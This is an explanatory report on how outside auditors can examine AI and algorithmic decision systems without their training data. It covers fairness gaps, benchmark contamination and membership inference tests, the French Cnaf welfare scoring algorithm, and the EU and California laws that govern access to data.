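In a real example, Singh and Castillo trained two kinds of model on the same prison records. CatBoost combines many decision trees, while SLIM adds up points for each risk factor. The gaps in the table are the largest differences in false positive rates between any two groups, averaged over ten training runs.

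| | CatBoost | SLIM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the test data | 63.6% | 64.6% |
| Gap on the training data | 17.8 points | 30.1 points |
| Gap on the test data | 11.4 points | 2.5 points |

An auditor who measured the gaps on the training data would have concluded that CatBoost was fairer, but SLIM had a much smaller gap on new cases. Chance may have contributed to the gaps on the test data, since some groups were small. Women made up only 655 of the 17,542 releases in the full data, which suggests that about 70 of the 1,881 test cases were women.

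Gaps can vary even when a developer repeats the same training procedure. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites research that found substantial differences between training runs and traced them to randomness in training.

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, calculated how much a developer could reduce a gap between groups without losing much accuracy. They counted any pattern of yes-or-no decisions about the people in a data set as a model. To reduce the gap in selection rates, they reversed the least certain decisions, since this lowered accuracy the least. Eliminating the gap lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on two data sets and by slightly more than two points on the third. Models drawn at random from those with similar accuracy had much larger gaps than the fairest ones. Ordinary training may be unable to produce some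 of these patterns, so the results are best read as an upper limit on what a developer could achieve.

Similarly accurate models can still agree about most people. Singh and Castillo compared 78 models with similar error rates and small gaps between groups. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time. The models mostly disagreed about people close to the cutoff. The researchers required all the models to meet the same fairness and design conditions, which may have made the models more alike than usual.

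### Which questions need training data

An auditor does not need training data to measure a gap between groups or to test whether changing one detail about a person changes the output. The need varies for other questions.

| Audit question | Does the auditor need training data? | What else does the auditor need? |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs stand in for a protected attribute? | No, if recent inputs are available | Group membership |
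| Was a group scarce among the examples? | Yes, or reliable counts from them | Figures for the people on whom the system is used |
| Did the selection or labelling of past cases favour one group? | Yes, including the labels | Records of how staff chose and labelled each case |
| Did the developer use the data lawfully? | Usually | Licences, consents and records of origin |
| Were test cases in the training data? | Yes, for a definite answer | The test cases |
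| Did a fault in the data cause a gap? | Usually | The training code and settings |

The last question takes the most work to answer. In Rotterdam, the shortage of young people in the training data could plausibly explain their high scores, but the journalists did not show that it did. An auditor with the labels and the training code could add more cases of young people, retrain the model and see whether their scores fell. Results can differ between training runs, so the auditor would have to train several models with the added cases and several without, then compare the averages.

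## Auditing when the training data are withheld

Companies usually refuse to hand over training data, which may contain trade secrets or personal records. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors often don't need access to the whole training process, because an audit method that has to work on many systems can't be tailored to each one.

Still, an auditor without the training data can't be sure whether a language model that answers 90% of a public test correctly has learned to solve such problems or has memorised the answers from a website. With a decision system, the auditor can't tell which audit cases resemble the ones the model learned from, so doesn't know which ones deserve a closer look. The auditor also can't usually trace a gap between groups to its cause. Auditors have developed substitutes for the data that reduce some of this uncertainty.

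### Tests for memorised benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of test items on which developers compare models. Most benchmarks are public, so copies end up in the web text that developers collect for training. Developers try to filter them out, but filters sometimes fail, and outsiders have to trust the developer's account of whether the filtering worked. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) devised a test for such contamination that requires only the probabilities a model assigns to text, described in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*.

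The test relies on the order of the questions, which is arbitrary in most benchmarks. A model that has never seen the published file should not systematically prefer its order to any other. A model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which. In the simplest version of the test, the auditor shuffles the questions m times and counts the number of shuffles, k, that the model finds more probable than the published order. Then

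p = (k + 1) ÷ (m + 1)

If the model never saw the file, a p-value of 0.05 or less will occur at most 5% of the time. But with 100 shuffles, p can't fall below about 0.01, and stronger evidence requires many more shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore divide the benchmark into about 50 blocks of consecutive questions and shuffle the questions within each block. For each block they calculate

s = log probability of the published order − average log probability of the shuffled orders

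If the model was not trained on the file, the values of s should average about zero. The auditor uses a t-test to check whether their average is higher than chance would explain.

To find out how sensitive this is, the researchers inserted ten small benchmarks into Wikipedia text and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on it.

| Copies of each benchmark in the training data | Benchmarks inserted | Benchmarks detected | p-values |
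|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | Less than one in ten billion |
| 50 or 100 | 4 | 4 | Practically zero |

In a further experiment, the test detected some benchmarks with as few as two copies in the training data, but the detection threshold was around four. A model trained on a single copy would therefore probably pass. Oren and colleagues cite research in which a single copy barely affected scores, so missing one matters less to an auditor worried about inflated scores than to one who wants to establish that a model was never trained on the benchmark.

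The test assumes that the questions are exchangeable, meaning that no order is more natural than another. Numbered questions or repeated items can violate this assumption, and a model may then assign a higher probability to the published order even if that order was not in its training data. Oren and colleagues suspect that at least 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, have this problem. As a check, they ran the test on a model trained only on biomedical literature, which could not have contained the benchmarks. The test also does not detect training on paraphrases or translations of the questions, or on their source material, and a dishonest developer could defeat it by shuffling the questions before training.

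Oren and colleagues tried the test on four general-purpose open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value, for Mistral on a set of science questions, was 0.001, which they caution is borderline given how many tests they ran. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of language models in many languages, reports more contamination. At a threshold of 0.001, the test flagged four multilingual benchmarks in versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral that their developers had trained to follow instructions.

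Some of those flags could be false alarms. The XQuAD benchmark has several questions about each passage, so a model might assign a higher probability to the published order because it keeps related questions together. However, the base version of Gemma was not flagged, which would be odd if the grouping alone caused the flags. The instruction training may have included the benchmarks, but only the developers' data could confirm this.

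Many vendors do not reveal the probability their models assign to text that a user supplies, so an auditor who cannot negotiate grey-box access can only use prompts. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) mentions guided prompting and asking a model to fill in a description of the data set. The auditor can also give the model the beginning of a test item and see whether it supplies the rest word for word. Such methods detect only strong memorisation, and nobody can calculate their false alarm rate in advance.

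### Membership inference

Membership inference means testing whether a particular item was in a model's training data. An auditor might use it to check whether a developer trained on someone's medical record, and a publisher might use it to check for a copyrighted article. The simplest method relies on models' tendency to assign higher probability to text they were trained on. However, models also assign high probability to ordinary, predictable text, whether or not they were trained on it.

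Stronger methods correct for this with reference models. The auditor trains many models, some with the item and some without, and observes how probable each finds it. The auditor then compares the audited model's score with both sets:

likelihood ratio = P(score | item in the training data) ÷ P(score | item not in the training data)

A high ratio suggests that the model trained on the item. For a large language model, training even one realistic reference model is very expensive.

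In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested several membership inference attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The models' training text was public, so the researchers could check the results. In most settings, the attacks barely did better than guessing. The researchers give two reasons. A language model sees a huge amount of text only a few times, so a single item leaves little trace. Items outside the training data can also overlap heavily with items inside it, since a news article that the developer never collected may share most of its sentences with one that it did.

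Duan and colleagues also explain why some earlier studies looked more successful. Those studies compared older texts inside the training data with newer texts outside it, so a method could succeed by recognising the period a text came from, without detecting whether the model was trained on it. An auditor who tests old articles against new ones would make the same mistake.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks that used reference models with up to 1 billion parameters. The attacks did better than guessing, but the area under the curve stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions, which is too weak to support accusations about single items. If a publisher asks about 1,000 articles, 100 of which were in the training data, a method that flags 20% of those 100 and 10% of the other 900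 would flag 20 articles correctly and 90 wrongly.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that the methods can still work when an auditor tests many documents together, because weak signals add up. Suppose training raises a paragraph's score by an average of one-tenth of a standard deviation. This is undetectable in one paragraph, but if the publisher compares 2,000 paragraphs with 2,000 that the model can't have seen, the difference is about 3.2 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. The hard part is finding unseen paragraphs of the same kind and period, though unpublished drafts might do. The shuffled-order test doesn't need unseen paragraphs because it compares the original with shuffled copies of the same text.

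Most models on sale in late 2026 are much larger than those in the experiments by Duan and Hayes. Larger models memorise more, but developers also train them on more text, so it is hard to predict whether membership inference works better on them. For now, an auditor can sometimes produce decent evidence that a developer trained a model on a large archive, but seldom that it used a particular page.

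### Fresh test items

Auditors can avoid many of these problems by writing new test items after the developer has finished training. A much lower score on the new items suggests that the model had memorised some of the old ones.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned more than 1,000 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while many of the strongest models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the old problems tended to have larger drops, which is consistent with their having memorised some of those problems.

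A drop in accuracy on new test items can also mean that the new items are harder. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by closely following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the models that did best on the old photographs generally did best on the new ones, which suggests that memorisation was not the main cause. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reanalysed the results and concluded that the selection procedure had made the new set harder, which explained all but about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop.

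An auditor can use older models to check whether new questions are harder than old ones. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 old questions correctly and 74% of 1,000 new ones. The 6-point drop has a margin of error of 3.7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But if models finished before the old questions were published also drop by 5 points, most of the difference probably comes from the new questions being harder.

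For a decision system, the fresh items are cases that arrived after the developer finished the model. A lender's auditor could compare the model's error rates on applications from before and after that date. A higher rate on the later applications might mean that the earlier ones were in the training data, or that the applicants had changed. Either way, the later rate is the better guide to how the model treats current applicants, although the auditor may have to wait years to learn whether borrowers repaid.

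Submitting new test questions through a vendor's website reveals them to the vendor, so keeping them secret requires an arrangement under which the developer never sees them.

### The French benefits algorithm

Sometimes an auditor knows enough about a model to run a copy of it. In France, campaigners and journalists did this with the algorithm that Cnaf, the national family benefits fund, uses to choose which households to check. The algorithm has been in use since 2010 and gives more than 13 million households a risk score each month. Investigators may visit a high-scoring household unannounced and examine its bank records.

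In late 2022, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and another campaign group persuaded France's commission on access to administrative documents that the fund should release the code of earlier versions. The fund had argued that fraudsters would use the code to put together convincing files. The code it first sent to La Quadrature du Net had almost all the variable names hidden, but it later sent two old versions with only a few hidden. The campaigners did not get any recipients' records.

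La Quadrature du Net's *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries* describes how the group made up five families with two children each, filled in about 30 variables for each family and ran the scoring code on them. A well-off family scored far lower than a family on minimum benefits or one with a disabled worker. The group warns that its simulations required many assumptions and that the scores are only indicative.

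Copying the formula also helped explain some of the results. The code had no variable for single mothers, but it counted the household's total income and the months its adults had worked in the past year. Two parents can work up to 24 months between them and a single parent only 12, so the formula put single parents at a disadvantage.

Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine* describes a more systematic analysis with the newspaper Le Monde, using the version introduced in 2014. That version adds up points for 33 variables and converts the total, or raw score, into a risk score between 0 and 1:

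risk score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−raw score))

A raw score of zero gives a risk score of 0.5. For each type of household, the reporters fixed its defining characteristics and found the lowest and highest raw scores possible when the other variables varied. They then averaged the risk score over that range. A family with a stable income averaged 0.33, and someone who worked while receiving disability benefits averaged 0.66. About 89% of the recipients the model flagged had a score of at least 0.6, so the reporters used 0.6 as an approximate cutoff.

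These averages treat every raw score between the two extremes as equally common, which is unlikely to be true of real households. The reporters also didn't know which characteristics occur together. Having a child aged 12 to 18 raises the score, for example, but the parents of teenagers are usually over 34, which lowers it. The average score of real disabled workers could therefore be quite different from 0.66.

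The effect of a single variable is more certain, because it comes directly from the formula. For example, the score rose if the recipient had last emailed the fund three or four months earlier, and fell if the gap was shorter or longer. This could push someone with a score of 0.52 over the cutoff. Auditors don't need data on real recipients to see that this rule is erratic.

The reporters could not calculate error rates for different groups from the copy. The fund released only totals, which showed that 35% of flagged households had to repay money, compared with about 15% in random checks in 2016 and 2017. The model evidently found overpayments more often than random checks did, but the reporters could not tell whether it was wrong more often about disabled people or single parents.

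The copy also could not show what caused the high scores. Unlike Rotterdam, the fund had trained its model on randomly chosen households, so a biased choice of past cases is an unlikely explanation. La Quadrature du Net blames the outcome that the fund chose to predict. It argues that most overpayments come from honest mistakes, which are most common in benefits with complicated rules, and that these benefits mainly go to poor people. If so, any model that predicts overpayments well will target poor people, and removing a few variables will make little difference. This seems plausible, but confirming it would require the results of individual investigations.

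In January 2026 the fund started using a new version of the model and published its code. The campaigners listed some of the model's weights in a brief to France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État (La Quadrature du Net, *Mémoire en observations*, 2026). The weights are odds ratios, which multiply the odds of an overpayment. The model calculates one score for months in which the fund had filled in the recipient's income in advance and another for months in which it had not, then combines them.

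| Characteristic | Odds ratio, income not pre-filled | Odds ratio, income pre-filled |
|---|---|---|
| Partner does not work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Child over 19 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Total benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Income of twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Anyone can now calculate the combined effect of several characteristics. In the first part of the model, a household with the first three characteristics has 1.3 × 1.5 × 2.7 = 5.3 times the odds of one without them. If the household without them had a predicted risk of 10%, the household with them would have a predicted risk of 37%.

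The weights alone do not show which groups have high scores in practice. For that, the campaigners relied on an internal study from October 2025, in which the fund's statisticians compared recipients in the top 5% of scores with all recipients in 2024. Single parents, especially women, were over-represented in the top 5%, as were couples with at least one foreign partner and households with a non-EU national. The brief does not list nationality among the criteria that raise the score, so an auditor with only the code might have missed this disparity.

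The fund disputes the reliability of its own study. The campaigners reply that the study covered every recipient, which rules out sampling error. They calculate that the fund uses the scores to select only about 1.9% of households for checks each year, but they consider it extremely unlikely that the disparities disappear within that smaller group. They are probably right, and the fund could find out by repeating the comparison for the households it checked. That comparison would still not show whether the over-represented groups were also wrongly flagged more often.

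The fund told the court that it needs the same criteria to calculate benefits, and that the model naturally selects more low-income households than better-off ones, but fewer of those with no income. In April 2026, it added that the model identifies people who are owed money and that the fund aims to limit discrimination with advice from its ethics committee (Cnaf, 2026). The score triggers only some checks. Staff open others because of inconsistencies in a file or reports from third parties, as Cnaf (2026) explains in its note on the new model, and an audit of the formula does not cover those.

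Fifteen organisations brought the case in October 2024, and ten more had joined by January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). At the end of January, the group still did not have the full code of the version of the algorithm in use when the case began. It expected a hearing in the spring, but no ruling appears to have been published.

The French auditors had the actual formula, but an auditor who knows only the type of model a company uses has to train a copy on other records. That copy may differ from the original in the respects the audit is meant to measure.

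### Public descriptions of training data

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a description of their training data, but not the data themselves. Using a template that the European Commission published in July 2025, developers report the approximate amount of each type of data, such as text or images, and the main sources, including public data sets, licensed data, web pages, user data and synthetic data. Large developers must also list the top 10% of the internet domains they collected web pages from, ranked by the amount of content collected. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to describe models that were already on the market.

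California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026 and covers generative AI systems available to Californians. The law requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their data sets, covering twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include the sources of the data, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, as Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reports.

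Such descriptions can help an auditor decide what to test. If a developer lists a website that hosts benchmarks among its main sources, the auditor should be more suspicious of high scores on those benchmarks. If nearly all the text is in English, the auditor might test other languages more thoroughly. But an auditor cannot tell from a list of domains which pages the developer kept after filtering, or from a statement that the data include personal information whose information it is. Auditors also have to take the descriptions on trust, since neither law gives them the data to check.

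Developers can still satisfy much of this with broad answers. For example, California's law lets them give the number of data points as a general range. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies working to comply by the middle of the year. But a company can comply without giving enough detail for an auditor to check whether the training data contain a particular test item or to count the examples from each group.

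Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the California law before it took effect. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said xAI's data sets were valuable because they were not public, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that the company relied on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator* points out.

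xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. In July the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in favour of greater transparency, as described in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). A coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups also supported the state. CAIDP expected a decision later in 2026, but none appears to have been published by early December. An analysis in Lawfare notes that the appeal could affect other AI transparency laws, because it turns on how strictly courts should examine rules that compel companies to speak.

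### Claims an auditor can support

With suitable audit data, an auditor who has never seen the training data can support claims such as these:

- The system selects women 10 percentage points less often than men.
- Recording a person as disabled raises their score by 0.05 when everything else stays the same.
- The model very probably trained on the published file of this benchmark. The auditor needs a very small p-value from the shuffled-order test, and no similar result from a model that can't have seen the file.
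- The model scores 6 points lower on new questions than on old ones of similar difficulty.

These claims remain unsupported without the training data or equally direct evidence from the developer:

- The model never saw the test items. A clean result from a contamination test does not rule out a single copy or a paraphrase.
- The developer trained on this particular person's record.
- The system does worse for a group because the training data contained too few people from it.
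- The developer removed all personal or unlawfully obtained material before training.

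## Laws that grant access to data and laws that restrict it

How much data an auditor can demand depends mostly on who the auditor is. In the European Union, a regulator can inspect nearly everything a developer used to build a high-risk AI system, but a newspaper investigating the same system has no general right to any of it.

| Who wants the data | What the law lets them demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
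| Market regulator | Training, validation and testing data of a high-risk AI system | Only what its task requires |
| Body that certifies high-risk systems | The same data | Most systems don't need outside certification |
| Firm hired for another kind of AI audit | Nothing beyond its contract | The audited organisation has to agree to the terms |
| Auditor of a very large online platform | All data relevant to the yearly audit | The platform chooses and pays the auditor |
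| University researcher | Some unpublished data from very large platforms | A regulator must approve the project |
| Journalist or campaign group | Documents that public bodies hold | Exemptions for privacy and trade secrets |

### Access under the AI Act

The AI Act's "high-risk" category includes systems for hiring, education, credit, policing and border control, as well as AI in some products that EU safety law already regulates. The data rules, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, bind the provider, meaning the organisation that develops a system and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. The provider must use "sufficiently representative" data, examine it for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, identify gaps, and record where the data came from and how people labelled it. Article 10 sets no minimum number of cases for any group. It helps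 auditors mainly because a provider who follows it will have the kind of records that the journalists in Rotterdam lacked, such as how the city chose its past cases.

The European Commission's *Article 74* gives "full access" to these data sets, remotely where appropriate, to market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check whether products comply with EU law. For banks the regulator is normally the financial supervisor, and for police and border systems it is usually the data protection authority. To see the source code, a regulator must also show that it needs the code to assess compliance and that tests based on the data and documents were not enough. These conditions are fairly close to Google's 2021 position on source code.

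The right covers data "used for the development" of the system. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, usually holds the records of decisions made since the launch, and a regulator would need its general powers over products to get them. Amsterdam's pilot showed that these records may matter most.

Private assessors get similar access when they act as notified bodies, which certify products before sale. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the provider applies to a notified body of its choice, which can inspect the training, validation and testing data and must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can also examine the trained model and its parameters, but only after other methods have failed. Notified bodies do much of the checking in medical AI, for example. Team-NB, their European association, expects them to need independent test sets as well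 as the manufacturers' own data (*European Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). For most other high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems.

Under the European Commission's proposed amendments, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as the Dutch institute that investigated the childcare benefits algorithm, would request information through the market regulator (*AI Omnibus Q&A session*, 2026). The regulator could impose sanctions if a provider refused, and these bodies would keep any stronger powers they have under other laws.

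The high-risk rules do not apply yet because a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The rules for listed uses such as hiring and credit now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market when its rules start is covered only if someone substantially modifies it later. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool from 2026 for years without the provider ever having to meet the standard for representative data.

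### Platform audits and researcher access

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives outsiders stronger rights. Its strictest rules apply to services that more than 45 million people in the EU use each month. Among other duties, these services must assess "systemic risks" such as illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, undergo independent audits, and give researchers data (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services as a very large search engine (European Commission, *Gesetz über digitale Dienste*, 2026).

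Article 37 requires an audit at least once a year, and the platform must give its auditors access to all relevant data and premises. An auditor of ChatGPT under this law therefore has a legal right of access that an auditor of a recruitment tool lacks. The weakness is that the platform chooses and pays the auditor. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the audited firm did.

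These audits also test whether the platform complies with the law, which rarely requires measuring error rates for each group. The platforms publish the reports, but Scott and Jahangir (2026) call them "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand" in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. They built an AI search tool to help people navigate the reports.

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data, described in Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from Ireland's media regulator. For data that are already public, such as posts, researchers apply directly to the platform. For unpublished data, they apply to a national regulator, which checks that they:

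- belong to a research organisation and are independent of commercial interests,
- disclose their funding and can keep the data secure,
- need the data to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them,
- will publish their results free of charge.

These criteria exclude most newspapers and commercial audit firms from the second route. The law does not cover lenders or employers, because they are not online platforms.

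University researchers have had little success with the second route so far. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports on a September 2026 talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. At the time of the talk, regulators had not approved any applications for unpublished data. They review each application over several rounds, and researchers must apply separately for each platform. The Irish regulator decides most cases because most of the platforms are based in Ireland. Applicants also have to guess what data a platform holds, because the catalogues that platforms must publish are superficial.

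During the drafting of the detailed rules, the platforms objected that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them carelessly. Weller replied that the platforms regularly sell such data. The objection has some merit for private messages or medical searches, but the security checks already address it. The Commission has also pressured individual companies. In July 2026 it accepted a plan from X, formerly Twitter, to meet its duties on transparency and researchers' access, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

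### Public records and courts

Freedom-of-information laws mostly apply to public bodies, so they are more useful for auditing a welfare office than a bank. The results of requests vary widely. ProPublica got individual COMPAS scores in Florida, Lighthouse Reports got a single model file from all its requests, and La Quadrature du Net got code but no recipients' records.

Agencies seem more willing to release code, manuals and totals than individual records, which usually fall under a privacy exemption. They also can't release information that nobody recorded. If a city bought its system, the vendor may hold the most useful files and call them trade secrets. Auditors will therefore probably do best to ask for the list of variables, any validation reports, and counts of decisions and errors for each group, without counting on getting individual records.

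Courts can order an organisation to disclose more, as they did for the researchers who audited the American immigration agency's risk tool. But lawsuits are slow, as the campaigners against the French benefits algorithm have found.

Individuals can also get information under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the company had used her data. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. One explanation cannot reveal differences between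 groups, but an auditor could compare explanations from many volunteers, allowing for the fact that they are not a random sample.

### Article 4a and its six conditions

Even an organisation that wants to check its own system for bias may not be allowed to hold the data it needs. The GDPR prohibits most uses of "special categories" of data. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) points out that, apart from age and sex, these categories cover every characteristic protected by EU non-discrimination directives. An organisation can ask people for explicit consent, but that consent is often invalid when the organisation has power over them, as a lender does over an applicant.

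The exception in Article 10(5) of the original AI Act covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a replaced it when the Omnibus entered into force, which Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* dates to 27 July 2026. It also covers deployers, and systems that are not high-risk. The Commission had proposed to let organisations use sensitive data where "necessary". The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), recommended keeping the older standard, "strictly necessary", and asked for examples of lower-risk systems that would justify an exception. Legislators kept the older standard and added examples. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits. Providers of high-risk systems can rely on Article 4a now, although their own duties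 start later.

The organisation must meet all six conditions, listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*.

**(a) Other data would not work.** The organisation must be unable to detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. If a statistics office can supply counts by origin, as it did for the Dutch student grants, a lender would find it hard to justify keeping its own file on ethnicity. If the only alternative is to guess ethnicity from names and addresses, the errors this causes are a good argument that the condition is met. Van Bekkum notes that synthetic data do not always remove the need for real data, because generating realistic artificial records requires real sensitive ones.

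**(b) Security and limits on re-use.** The organisation must set technical limits on re-use of the data and protect it with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.

**(c) Controlled access.** Only authorised people with confidentiality obligations may see the data, and the organisation must document who sees it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of questions for companies preparing to comply, asks whether logs record every access to the data. An outside auditor could ask for those logs without seeing anyone's ethnicity.

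**(d) No other parties.** The data must not be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties".

**(e) Deletion.** The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that this assumes a single round of testing, whereas AI agents need continuing checks. Deletion also prevents an auditor who arrives a year later from repeating the organisation's analysis, so the organisation should at least keep the counts for each group and the code that produced them.

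**(f) Written reasons.** The organisation must record why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have worked. These records are an obvious first request for an auditor.

Strict necessity also affects sample size. Van Bekkum suggests that providers can often test a subsample instead of everyone. The lender in the earlier examples needs about 1,700 people, half from each group, for an 80% chance of detecting its 6-point gap. If it doesn't already know who belongs to which group, it has to sample at random and record the ethnicity of about 13,700 applicants, of whom only about 410 will be from the minority. A lender that collects as little data as possible may have too small a sample to detect the gap.

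The exception does not replace the rest of the GDPR, which also requires a lawful basis for any use of personal data. Van Bekkum thinks the best basis for providers is their legal obligation to examine their data for bias. Deployers can't easily rely on this basis, because Article 4a expressly creates no obligation for them. The EDPB and EDPS had warned that optional wording would cause legal uncertainty. A private deployer might rely on its "legitimate interest" in preventing discrimination, but people can then object to the use of their data. If many do, the sample may no longer be representative.

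### Whether an outside auditor may see the data

Read literally, condition (d) stops an organisation from giving its ethnicity data to an outside auditor. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) considers a similar case, in which European developers of a recruitment system share sensitive data with overseas researchers who specialise in unbiased AI. It concludes that the sharing would breach the AI Act, although the GDPR has arrangements for it. Van Bekkum argues that the exception covers providers but not third parties, and that a provider may not share the data even with the deployer. Both works discuss the old Article 10(5), but the wording of this condition has hardly changed.

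There is a case that a hired auditor may see the data, though no published commentary appears to argue it in detail. Condition (c) allows access by "authorised persons" and does not require them to be employees. The GDPR also distinguishes a "third party" from a "processor", a contractor that handles data on the organisation's instructions. If "other parties" means "third parties", an auditor hired as a processor could work on the file under a confidentiality agreement. Orrick's short client note summarises the condition as "limits on onward sharing", which is milder than a ban, but does not discuss auditors.

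This argument is hard to apply to independent auditors, because a processor follows its client's instructions, while an independent auditor has to decide what to measure. The more independent the auditor is, the more it looks like a separate party. The argument also does not cover researchers whom the organisation has not hired.

The Act's access rules can support either side. Regulators and notified bodies may inspect a provider's data sets, and Article 4a does not list them as exceptions, so condition (d) probably can't mean that no outsider may ever see sensitive data. But elsewhere in the Act, legislators named the outsiders who get access, and private auditors are not among them. Until a court or regulator settles the matter, the strict reading is safer to plan for. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board were preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit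 together, which could help. Holstege and colleagues cite the uncertainty as a reason to develop bias tests that need no data on group membership.

The strict reading still leaves auditors some options. Condition (d) restricts sensitive data that an organisation holds under the exception, so an auditor can still compare men and women or age groups under ordinary privacy rules. An auditor can also ask people directly for explicit consent, and may find it easier to obtain validly than an employer or lender would. Or the organisation can run the auditor's code on its own records and release only totals, as Amsterdam did for Lighthouse Reports. Totals that can't be traced to individuals are no longer personal data. The condition restricts incoming data less than outgoing data, and Van Bekkum adds that a provider may apparently still receive anonymised data from bodies that collected them lawfully,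 such as statistics offices.

### Trade secrets and contracts

Zaccour and colleagues mention intellectual property and the fear that people will game the system among the reasons companies give for refusing access. Patents and copyright fit AI systems poorly, so many companies rely on trade secrets, which lose their value once competitors know them.

That is a good argument against publishing training data, but a weaker one against showing the data to an auditor bound to secrecy. Raji and colleagues examined 13 audit schemes in other fields, from organic labelling to clinical trials, and found that all of them gave auditors some access to confidential information. Financial auditors see a company's accounts, and nursing home inspectors see clinical records. The AI Act takes the same approach by requiring regulators to keep the information they obtain confidential.

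The fear of gaming is more reasonable for a fraud model, since someone who knows the criteria can adapt a claim to them. But a fraudster can learn very little from counts of past decisions by group. The French benefits fund had also said that fraudsters would exploit the code of such models, but it weakened that argument when it published the code of its 2026 model. On privacy, Zaccour and colleagues cite research by Edelson, Graef and Lancieri, who concluded that legal and technical measures together can give auditors the access they need within privacy law.

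The audited organisation may also game the audit. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals, which patients rated as cleaner during inspection periods. Another study found that audits by the accounting firm PwC missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. An AI company could do the same by choosing which records to hand over.

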